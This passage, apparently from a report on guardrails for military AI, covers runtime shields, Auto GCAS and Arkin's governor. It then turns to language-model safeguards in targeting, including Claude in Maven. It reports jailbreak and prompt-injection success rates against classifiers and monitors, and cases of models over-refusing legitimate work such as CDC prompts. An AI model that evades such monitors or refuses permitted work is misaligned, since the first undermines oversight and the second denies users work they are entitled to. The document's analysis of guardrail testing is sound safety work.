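The software repeats this until nothing more drops out. The shield then allows only actions that lead to the remaining states.

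If the radar is guaranteed to detect a crewed aircraft only two steps before it reaches the corridor, an interceptor three steps from the edge might not leave in time. The shield therefore blocks the interceptor from flying that deep, even when the sky is empty and a rule that checked only the present moment would allow it.

The guarantee covers every sequence of events in the model, but no others. The shield's proof does not apply, for example, to a helicopter that takes off beside the corridor with less than two steps' warning. The model also grows quickly as aircraft are added. With 1,000 possible positions for the interceptor and 1,000 for an aircraft, there are a million combinations, and a second aircraft makes it a billion. Engineers therefore use a coarser model, which makes the shield refuse more flights that would have been safe.

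### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence that an output guardrail can work in military service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which guards against human errors by taking control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as its first worked example of runtime assurance and treats the pilot as the untrusted controller.

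The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, if the system predicts a collision, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, required that it activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pilots might switch off a system that took control during ordinary low flying.

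Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or lose track of which way is up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, testers flew 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, some over the canyons of the Sierra Nevada, before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service in 2014. If every recovery had succeeded and the cases had been independent, testers could have been 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about 0.2 per cent.

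Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably an older count, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths from ground collisions. Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither count shows how often it failed to act. Still, the dozen or so cases in which an aircraft heading for the ground recovered automatically are good evidence that the system can prevent crashes.

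More military aircraft are getting the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the F-16 version is being upgraded.

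Taiwan's F-16s still lacked a ground-collision avoidance system when one of the jets crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a near miss a month earlier, when a pilot blacked out and his aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before another pilot's radio calls woke him. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and adapting the system to them took years. The air force hoped to begin installation at the end of 2026. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming the January crash on the missing system, because it relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails. The interceptor's guardrail would have the same weakness if it shared a computer with the planning software.

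### Limits around learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School lets AI fly with human pilots on board. In 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that it carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour the following year.

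In April 2026, AI used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force statement published by EIN Presswire, reports that in a parallel set of tests, the Air Force Test Pilot School tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The school also put another company's AI on the X-62. A guardrail that does not depend on how the AI works should make it easier to switch from one AI to another.

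The 27 intercepts are weak evidence that the safety rules work, because the Air Force and Lockheed Martin did not report how often the AI tried to break a limit or whether the rules stopped it each time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in 2024 that the pilots on board had not needed to take over during the dogfights. That is encouraging about the AI, but DARPA did not report these details either.

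The pilots are also part of the safety design because they can take over when both the AI and the automatic limits fail. The interceptor has no one on board to do this. More evidence may come from a larger group of aircraft, as the Air Force has begun piloted flights and autonomy tests on other F-16s modified for AI (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

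### Position is easier to guarantee than identity

Auto GCAS has a simple problem to solve. The ground is stationary, mapped and not disguised, so the system never has to identify what it is avoiding.

A limit based on geometry depends on quantities that engineers can measure beforehand. They can fly the interceptor over surveyed points to find its position error, and brake it a few hundred times to find its stopping distance. If the position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres, a 15-metre margin is too small only about once in 740 cases. This holds for any target, including a type of aircraft nobody has seen before.

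A guardrail that limits targets by identity depends on the classifier identifying them correctly. If it permits attacks only on objects that the classifier labels as drones, it will not block the two launches a month against crewed aircraft that the classifier mislabels as drones. A mathematical proof that the guardrail always follows its rule would not make the airfield any safer.

Engineers can sometimes have a guardrail check where a target is instead of what it is. The landing corridor does this, and a height limit could protect more aircraft. If light aircraft around the airfield normally stay above 150 metres except when taking off or landing, a ban on attacks above that height would protect most of those outside the corridor. But hostile drones could then approach at 200 metres without being attacked, and a microlight at 100 metres would still be at risk.

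Geometric limits can fail when position data is wrong. Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. An opponent can jam or fake satellite signals, so the interceptor's guardrail should check its satellite position against the ground radar. Confirming the interceptor's position is still easier than recognising every kind of crewed aircraft, because the position has one right answer that several instruments can measure.

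### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the late 2000s, was the first detailed design for building the law of war into an output guardrail. Arkin placed it between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks, so it could stop an attack regardless of how the AI had selected it.

The governor's inputs are the proposed attack, sensor data on the target and its surroundings, and the mission's rules. Each rule is either a prohibition, such as a ban on attacking protected buildings, or an obligation, such as an order to attack a named type of target in a given area. The governor permits an attack only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

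If the attack passes, a second stage checks proportionality. The software estimates the civilian harm from different weapons and release positions, and searches for a combination that achieves the attack's aim with the least damage. If the harm would still be too great relative to the target's military value, the governor blocks the attack. An operator can override it, but the system is designed to record who did so and why.

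Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because the rules protect such places. In another, the target is near civilian buildings, and the governor selects a method of attack that limits damage to them.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey and other critics object that the difficult part is identifying people and places correctly, which has to happen before the governor runs. In the simulation, the software was given the identities of the fighters and the location of the cemetery. No sensor provides that information reliably in a real war, and even a governor with perfect logic will permit an attack on a wedding party if its inputs label the guests as fighters. The second stage also needs a common scale for military value and civilian harm, which the law does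 not provide.

Arkin replies partly by comparing machines with human soldiers. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, while a machine has no need to shoot first to protect itself. He therefore hopes that machines could eventually follow the law better than people do in some narrow situations. He may be right, but his demonstrations do not test this, because they include neither real sensors nor human soldiers for comparison. The structure of his design is more convincing. Requiring a positive reason to attack would improve the interceptor's guardrail too, as long as engineers base as many of the rules as possible on facts the guardrail can check.

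### The human veto

In many systems, a human operator is the last check on an attack. Under an approval rule, the system holds fire until the operator approves the attack. Under a veto rule, it attacks unless the operator stops it, so the attack goes ahead if the operator is distracted or unsure.

A veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it. Suppose the radar detects a drone 3 kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres a second, and the interceptor must hit it at least 500 metres from the airfield. The drone reaches that line in 50 seconds. Tracking and labelling take 8 seconds, and launching the interceptor and flying it to the line take about 10, so the operator has about 32 seconds to decide. If the drone flies low behind trees and the radar first detects it at 1.5 kilometres, the operator has only about 2 seconds, which is too short to use the veto sensibly.

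Having time to decide is not enough if the operator defers to the machine. The best-known examples involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had limited contact with other units that might have recognised the aircraft.

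The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for classifying such missiles were too broad, and that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. It concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. The crew could have vetoed the launch, but they had little information beyond the system's incorrect classification.

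On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after mistaking the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, a commander had ordered the launchers to be ready but had not ordered an attack. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Keeping the launchers on standby had served as an interlock that prevented firing, and the order removed it without anyone intending a launch.

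In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and called for more operator involvement and control. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually. An airfield with regular civil traffic faces a similar risk.

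These cases suggest that operators need evidence that does not come from the classifier, such as the object's height, its course and the airfield's list of expected arrivals. They also need practice with false alarms so that they learn to recognize wrong labels. With the corridor rule in force, about one wrong launch still gets past the guardrail every two months. An operator who stops half of these reduces the rate to about one every four months, but an operator who nearly always agrees with the display barely changes it.

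### When no safe fallback exists

An output guardrail can help only if there is a better action than the one the AI proposed, and sometimes there is none. For example, an F-16 can enter a dive so steep and low that no pull-up will save it. ASTM includes the case in which the backup takes over correctly but still cannot keep the aircraft within its bounds.

The interceptor can also end up with no safe option. If it is above a crowded road with a failing battery, it will fall on someone whether it brakes, turns or continues. If it destroys itself in the air, the pieces will land on the road. ASTM sensibly suggests choosing the recovery action with the lowest risk, but someone has to rank the outcomes before the flight.

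It is better to avoid such positions by allowing the launch, and each later command, only when a fallback is available. Suppose the battery lasts 90 seconds and the nearest empty field is 2 kilometres away. At 60 metres a second the interceptor needs about 33 seconds to reach the field, so the guardrail must send it there no later than about 57 seconds after launch, even if it is close to its target. If no empty ground is within reach, the interceptor should not take off.

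That rule does not help when holding fire is also dangerous, as in the attack through smoke. If a hostile drone is heading for a full terminal while an airliner crosses the interceptor's only path to the drone, neither firing nor holding fire is safe, and a commander or operator has to choose which people to put at risk.

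## Guardrails on language models in military use

The interceptor's guardrails compare a position, a speed or a label with a limit that engineers set beforehand. A guardrail can measure much less in the output of a language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. That output may be a summary, a legal assessment or a list of targets, and whether it is acceptable depends on what the words mean and how people will use them.

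### Target lists and weapons

The best-documented military case involves Claude, Anthropic's language model, which American forces used in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons based on stocks and past results, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. The military hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write that Claude and Maven generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets, so accounts differ on the system's share.

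Maven supports planning and targeting. According to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, it did not become an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, because people still made the decision to strike. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster".

The pace still matters, since a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Checking each for 15 minutes would take 250 officer-hours, or ten to eleven officers on duty around the clock. A large headquarters could manage that, but it is not clear from the strike figures whether anyone did. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told the Post that people need to check such output because "AI gets it wrong". David Leslie, an ethicist at Queen Mary University of London, warned of "cognitive off-loading", in which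 people feel detached from a decision because a machine did the thinking.

Any weakness in the checks now affects many users. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven, up from just over 20,000 in May 2025. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

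The airfield could also use a language model to read flight plans and radio transcripts and answer the operator's questions about a track. As long as the operator decides on each launch, the model only gives advice. If engineers connected its recommendation directly to the launcher, the same model would become part of an autonomous weapon.

### Refusals, classifiers, permissions and action checks

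Developers first train the model to refuse certain requests. These refusals come from the model itself, so they are not guardrails in the narrow sense, and they can go wrong like any learned behaviour. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

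A classifier outside the model can check the prompt, the answer or both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired an input classifier with an output classifier. Developers use a written policy on what is harmful and what is allowed to generate many artificial examples, then train a classifier on them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs harmful examples with harmless ones close to the boundary between the two, so that the classifier does not just learn to flag alarming words. Its policy has thousands of subcategories, but in use the classifier returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and the most likely category of harm. Other software then allows, blocks or refers the request.

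*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. To save computing, the system first screens every exchange with a lightweight classifier and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a more accurate classifier.

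Tool permissions limit what a model can do. A language model becomes an agent when software lets it call tools, such as a database search or a command to another machine. That software can reject any call not on a permitted list, whatever the model writes. The airfield assistant could have permission to read tracks and flight plans but no access to the launch command. This restriction is about as reliable as the interceptor's key switch, provided the model can't use a permitted tool to get around it.

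People often write such limits as instructions to the model instead. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) found that only 4.4 per cent of the security rules programmers had written in plain language for a coding agent had a matching control built into the agent's software. The rest depended on the model following them or on some further check.

An action check inspects each call an agent proposes before the call runs. *ConfGuard* (2026) uses a physical estimate of a machine's condition to check calls from an agent that schedules the machine's maintenance. *Parallax* (2026) uses fixed rules and classifiers, and sends some actions to a separate AI judge.

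Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, has fewer guardrails than the commercial version. It records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. In the main military case, Anthropic contributed trained behaviour, monitoring and a contract, but no classifier that could stop an answer. Palantir or the military may have added other checks.

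### What the filters catch and what they cost

Anthropic's commercial classifiers now need much less computation. The 2025 system refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and added 23 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system refuses 0.05 per cent and uses a fortieth of the computation of their first combined classifier. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, put the added computation at roughly 1 per cent. The other figures support this estimate, since the first combined classifier used about 50 per cent more computation than the 2025 system, and 23 × 1.5 ÷ 40 is about 0.9 per cent.

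The miss rate is harder to establish. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite Anthropic's finding that the original classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. For the newer systems, Anthropic counted serious flaws per thousand test queries. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 against the first combined classifier, about half the rate. But if both systems were equally weak and the flaws independent, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence for the final system is better, since testers spent more than 1,700 hours without finding one method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

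Those questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they show little about how well a classifier would enforce a rule on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Determined users and capable agents have also got past similar safeguards. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) describes recent misuse of a commercial model.

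The refusal rate may not hold for military work either. Anthropic measured its rates on ordinary customers, who seldom ask about bombs. Users in a targeting office ask about them in nearly every prompt, so a filter built for the public could refuse a large share of legitimate work. Even at a rate of 0.05 per cent, Maven's 100,000 users would get 1,000 refusals a day if each sent 20 prompts, and at the older rate they would get 7,600.

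Results from other developers vary widely. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested a small, fast classifier on 607 cases from the field it was built for. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a defence against hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

| Guardrail and setting | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| *COGNIT-Guard* | 1.6% | 0.4% |
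| *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, counting referrals to a person as alarms | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| The same test run, counting only outright blocks | 99.2% | 1.5% |
| *Parallax*, default setting | 1.1% | 0% |
| *Parallax*, strictest setting | 0% | 36% |

The low false-alarm rate for *COGNIT-Guard* is based on one error in 238 harmless cases, so the true rate could plausibly be near 2 per cent. The layered defence referred almost everything it caught to a person and blocked very little itself. Its effectiveness therefore depends on that person having time to review what it refers. The interceptor's operator faces the same difficulty in a large attack.

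Many developers publish only an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful cases a filter catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are right):

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*RealGuard* (2026) reports a score of 82.8 per cent on requests, against 68.8 for the older Llama Guard 3. A filter could score 82.8 per cent by missing 17 per cent of harmful requests with 17 per cent of its alarms false, or by missing 5 per cent with 27 per cent of its alarms false. A commander would want to know which of these applied. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) sensibly recommends comparing how much filters catch at a fixed, low false-alarm rate.

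A filter can be too slow for some military uses. Some filters write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured a response time of about 10 seconds for one of these and 68 milliseconds for a filter that returns only a label, which was also more accurate at judging answers. If the interceptor and an aeroplane are closing at 110 metres a second, the distance between them shrinks by 1,100 metres in 10 seconds and by about 7 metres in 68 milliseconds. An analyst reading a report could wait for the slower filter.

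Checks on a machine's planned actions also tend to raise more false alarms than checks on its inputs. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that control a body such as a robot's, Llama Guard's false-alarm rate was 2.7 per cent at the perception stage and 18.4 per cent at the planning stage. The slowest guardrail made safe tasks take 20 times as long.

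### Why a written rule is harder to verify than a distance

Testers can verify the interceptor's 160-metre limit because a metre has an agreed definition. They also have good reason, from physics, to expect that a guardrail that works at 40 and 50 metres a second will work at 45. A rule such as "do not help direct an autonomous weapon" sets no measurable limit. The airfield assistant might summarise a track, rank it as the most dangerous, or write "launch now", and reasonable people could disagree about which of these counts as directing the weapon.

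The judge that applies the rule is usually also a learned model, as opaque as the interceptor's classifier. It can give different scores to two prompts with the same meaning, so a correct verdict on one is weaker evidence about the other than a braking test at one speed is about a nearby speed. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* indicates how far such a judge can differ from careful human reviewers. Its automatic classifier found a matching control for 16.6 per cent of the security rules, nearly four times the share that human reviewers accepted.

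Harm can also depend on facts that the classifier never receives. A request for the vehicles usually parked outside a building at dawn may help plan an evacuation or an attack. Supplying the background would help, but it would also give an opponent more places to plant misleading instructions. *Parallax* therefore withholds the conversation and the task from its judge. The three attacks that succeeded at the default setting all involved ambiguous actions whose harm the judge could not determine without that background.

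Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking a quantity instead of a meaning, but this protects only the quantity they check. *ConfGuard* protects decisions about how urgently a machine needs maintenance. It barely reduced the success rate of attacks on the choice of parts or the schedule, from 18 to 16 per cent. A second monitor, which traced where instructions came from, stopped those attacks but referred 24 per cent of the queries to a person.

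Every entry on a target list has coordinates, so software could compare the list with a map of schools, hospitals and other protected places before an officer sees it. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a school that appeared to be close to a barracks, killing 165 people, according to state media. The Decoder does not report that Maven had suggested the target. A map check could be applied to any target, whoever suggested it, but it would help only if the map marked the building as a school.

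### Anthropic's two red lines

Anthropic's terms for military customers always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", and Hegseth's January strategy then required every AI contract to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept these two. On 27 February 2026, when Hegseth's deadline expired, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

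The Pentagon's best argument is about authority, since voters and courts can hold a government to account for how it fights but cannot do the same to a company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. An operator with half a minute to decide would not have time to call. A supplier could also train new refusals into its next model, and soldiers might discover them only in combat.

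Anthropic's best argument is that it built the model, has studied how it fails, and concluded that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei offered to help it change suppliers. "Lawful" is also a low standard for autonomous weapons in the United States, because most of the specific limits are departmental policy, which officials can rewrite or waive.

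The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. Officials therefore had little reason to fear that the company would switch Claude off during an operation. Their worry about the next model is more reasonable, although the Pentagon can test each model before accepting it. Anthropic's red lines also protected less than the public argument suggested. They were purely contractual, and because Anthropic cannot see the prompts, it probably would not have known if an officer had used Claude to direct an autonomous weapon.

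The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and she permanently blocked one designation (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026) and that the label depends on what the company does, not on its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon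 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

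### Would a cloud-only model stay out of a weapon?

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's designation. To enforce its ban on directing autonomous weapons, the company relies on its own classifiers and on running the model only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. The reasoning is that a weapon that must decide in real time needs its model on board, and a connection to a data centre can be cut. The best argument for this approach is that it tries to enforce the limit by design while leaving operational decisions to the government.

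The interceptor is a test of that reasoning. Suppose a cloud model takes three seconds to reply, including the radio link. At a closing speed of 110 metres a second, the gap between the interceptor and a light aeroplane shrinks by 330 metres in that time, and the interceptor must start its turn no later than 300 metres away. The condition therefore does keep the cloud model from steering the last part of the flight, because the model is too slow and a jammer could cut it off completely.

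A language model confined to a data centre can still choose the target. When the radar detects a drone at 3 kilometres, there are about 32 seconds to decide whether to launch. A cloud model could pick the track and send the order in three seconds, and simple onboard software could do the rest. Such a system would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even though the language model runs only in the data centre.

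Anthropic rejected the cloud-only premise for similar reasons. An article in The Atlantic, quoted in Transformer, describes the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones already used in Ukraine often run a small vision model on board for split-second recognition, while other processing happens in the cloud.

Cloud deployment is useful to a supplier mainly if the supplier can see and control what happens there. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon through partners' platforms and could not see or control what happened on them. OpenAI has promised to run its own classifiers, which would address this if the government lets the classifiers block requests. OpenAI's agreement also provides for human control "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires" it. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so this clause may add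 little.

A rule on tool permissions would enforce the red line more directly than a rule on location. If the model cannot send a launch order, and launching requires an operator to turn a key, where the model runs matters much less. But an operator who turns the key whenever the model recommends it would, in practice, leave the decision to the model.

### Who tests the guardrails

Several organizations can each build part of the guardrails on a military language model, and each can change its part without the others. The vendor trains the model to refuse certain requests and perhaps trains the classifiers, a company such as Palantir builds the software around the model, and the armed forces decide which tools and data the model may use.

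Vendors know their classifiers best, but they have an interest in how the tests turn out. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, all work for Anthropic. They also tested a commercial product, so a military version without the blocking classifier needs its own tests.

The Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluated every new Claude model before approving it for operations. They gave each model prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic responded to questions but did not run or supervise the tests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This arrangement is sensible for judging a model, but testing its guardrails would also mean checking the permissions, filters and instructions around it, in the combination that soldiers will use.

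The number of models makes testing harder. In May the Pentagon went from one to eight approved vendors of advanced models on its most highly classified networks, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match. If each vendor released a new model every three months, testers would face 32 a year. If each evaluation took 30 days, in line with the department's adoption target, two or three would be under way at all times. Testers also could not rely on the detailed procedures in the 2024 test manual, which does not cover generative AI.

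The military could reduce the testing load by owning the checks that do not depend on a particular model, such as the launch permission and the map of protected places. Its testers would still have to test these checks with each new model, but they would not have to learn a new design every few weeks. They could also keep a private set of test cases that no vendor has seen. But only the vendor can say which refusals it meant to train. If it does not disclose them, testers who see a model refuse a lawful order cannot tell whether the refusal is a fault or intended.

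## Testing guardrails before deployment

A guardrail is easiest to test in stages. Testers try it alone, then with the AI component it limits, then in the whole system with its crew, and finally write an argument for what the results justify. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends starting small because such a system could face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions, far too many to test on the complete system. It also warns that no single method gives enough evidence. Simulations have to simplify situations to cover a vast number of them, and accurate, realistic trials are too expensive to run often.

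### From the guardrail alone to the whole system

To test the interceptor's output guardrail alone, testers disconnect the classifier and the planning software and write the proposals themselves. Using a year of the airfield's radar records, they can propose a launch that the guardrail should block for every crewed aircraft, and one that it should allow for every drone. A computer can run thousands of these tests in an hour. Some should run on the interceptor's own processor to check timing, because if a limit assumes the guardrail answers within 0.4 seconds, a correct answer after 0.6 seconds is too late. These tests show whether the guardrail follows its rule and how quickly, but not which mistakes the AI will make, because the testers wrote the proposals.

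Testers then connect the real classifier and planning software, which can expose faults that neither part has alone. Suppose the planning software repeats a blocked proposal every second, and an aeroplane near the edge of the corridor appears to be outside it in 1 per cent of radar readings. If the radar errors are independent, the chance that at least one proposal gets through within a minute is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45 per cent. Tested alone, the guardrail would show a miss rate of 1 per cent. Engineers could fix the fault by making each block last several minutes.

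Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for a model and its monitor together. Safety gain is the benefit of having the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the harm the monitor does to the system's performance. If the classifier alone would cause 100 wrong launches in a large simulated trial, and 40 remain with the guardrail, the safety gain is 60 launches and the residual hazard is 40. If the guardrail also blocks 200 good launches, the availability cost is 200. Testers must first decide how much each outcome matters, and Guerin and colleagues show that these decisions affect how good a monitor appears.

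In the last stage, the airfield's own crew operates the whole system, with its real radar, launcher and radio links. These trials show whether operators notice a referral from the guardrail, understand it and decide in time. A trial that keeps operators alert can't show how they behave on an ordinary night. When half the tracks in a two-hour trial are staged light aircraft, operators soon learn to check every track, but in service the classifier proposes a wrong launch only about twice a month. Hiding a few challenges in full-length shifts gives a fairer result, but at three a shift, running 299 of them takes 100 shifts.

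Live trials also need protection in case the guardrail fails. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes such protection for an aircraft flown by a neural network. The network's commands pass through a runtime assurance module. A separate monitor gives control to a human safety pilot if the aircraft breaks a preset limit or the pilot asks for it. The crew can also switch the runtime assurance off or change its settings.

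A safety pilot lets testers see the guardrail fail without losing the aircraft, but complicates the scoring. If the pilot takes over before the guardrail should have acted, the flight doesn't show whether the guardrail would have worked, and counting it as a success would make the miss rate look too low. Testers also need to record the guardrail's settings, because results at one threshold may not hold at another.

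### Choosing the challenges

Suppose ten factors affect the guardrail, such as the light, the wind, the type of aircraft and the state of its transponder, and each has four levels. There are then 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and testing them all at one a minute, day and night, would take about two years.

Many software faults depend on only one or two factors, so combinatorial testing reduces the number of test runs by covering every combination of levels for each pair of factors. Ten factors with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations, for a total of 720. Each run covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all.

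Such a set may still omit the light aeroplane at dusk with a dead transponder, because that case combines three factors. Thirty runs can include at most 3,600 of the 7,680 three-way combinations. Covering all 7,680 takes at least 64 runs and usually more. A pair may also appear only once, so the tests could easily miss a fault that occurs in one flight out of five.

In an automated search, a program runs the simulator, measures how close the guardrail came to failing, and changes the conditions to bring the next run closer to failure. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, tests that a system is sure to pass or sure to fail provide little useful evidence, so some search tools concentrate on conditions where small changes alter the outcome. For example, the interceptor might avoid an oncoming aeroplane if the guardrail turns it away at 400 metres but not at 200. The program can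 halve this interval with each run, locating the minimum safe distance to within about 20 centimetres in ten runs. Engineers can compare the result with the 300 metres they calculated, then repeat the search with a tailwind.

Search results do not give the miss rate in real traffic, because search tests bad conditions more often than they occur. Testers can correct for deliberate over-sampling if they know how often each kind of case arises. Suppose half the test cases involve microlights, which make up 2 per cent of crewed traffic, and the guardrail misses 10 per cent of microlights and 0.5 per cent of other aircraft. The raw miss rate is 5.25 per cent. Weighted by real traffic, it is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.5, or about 0.7 per cent. The weighted figure is the right one for predicting accidents, but it understates the risk to microlight pilots, whose aircraft the guardrail misses 10 per cent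 of the time.

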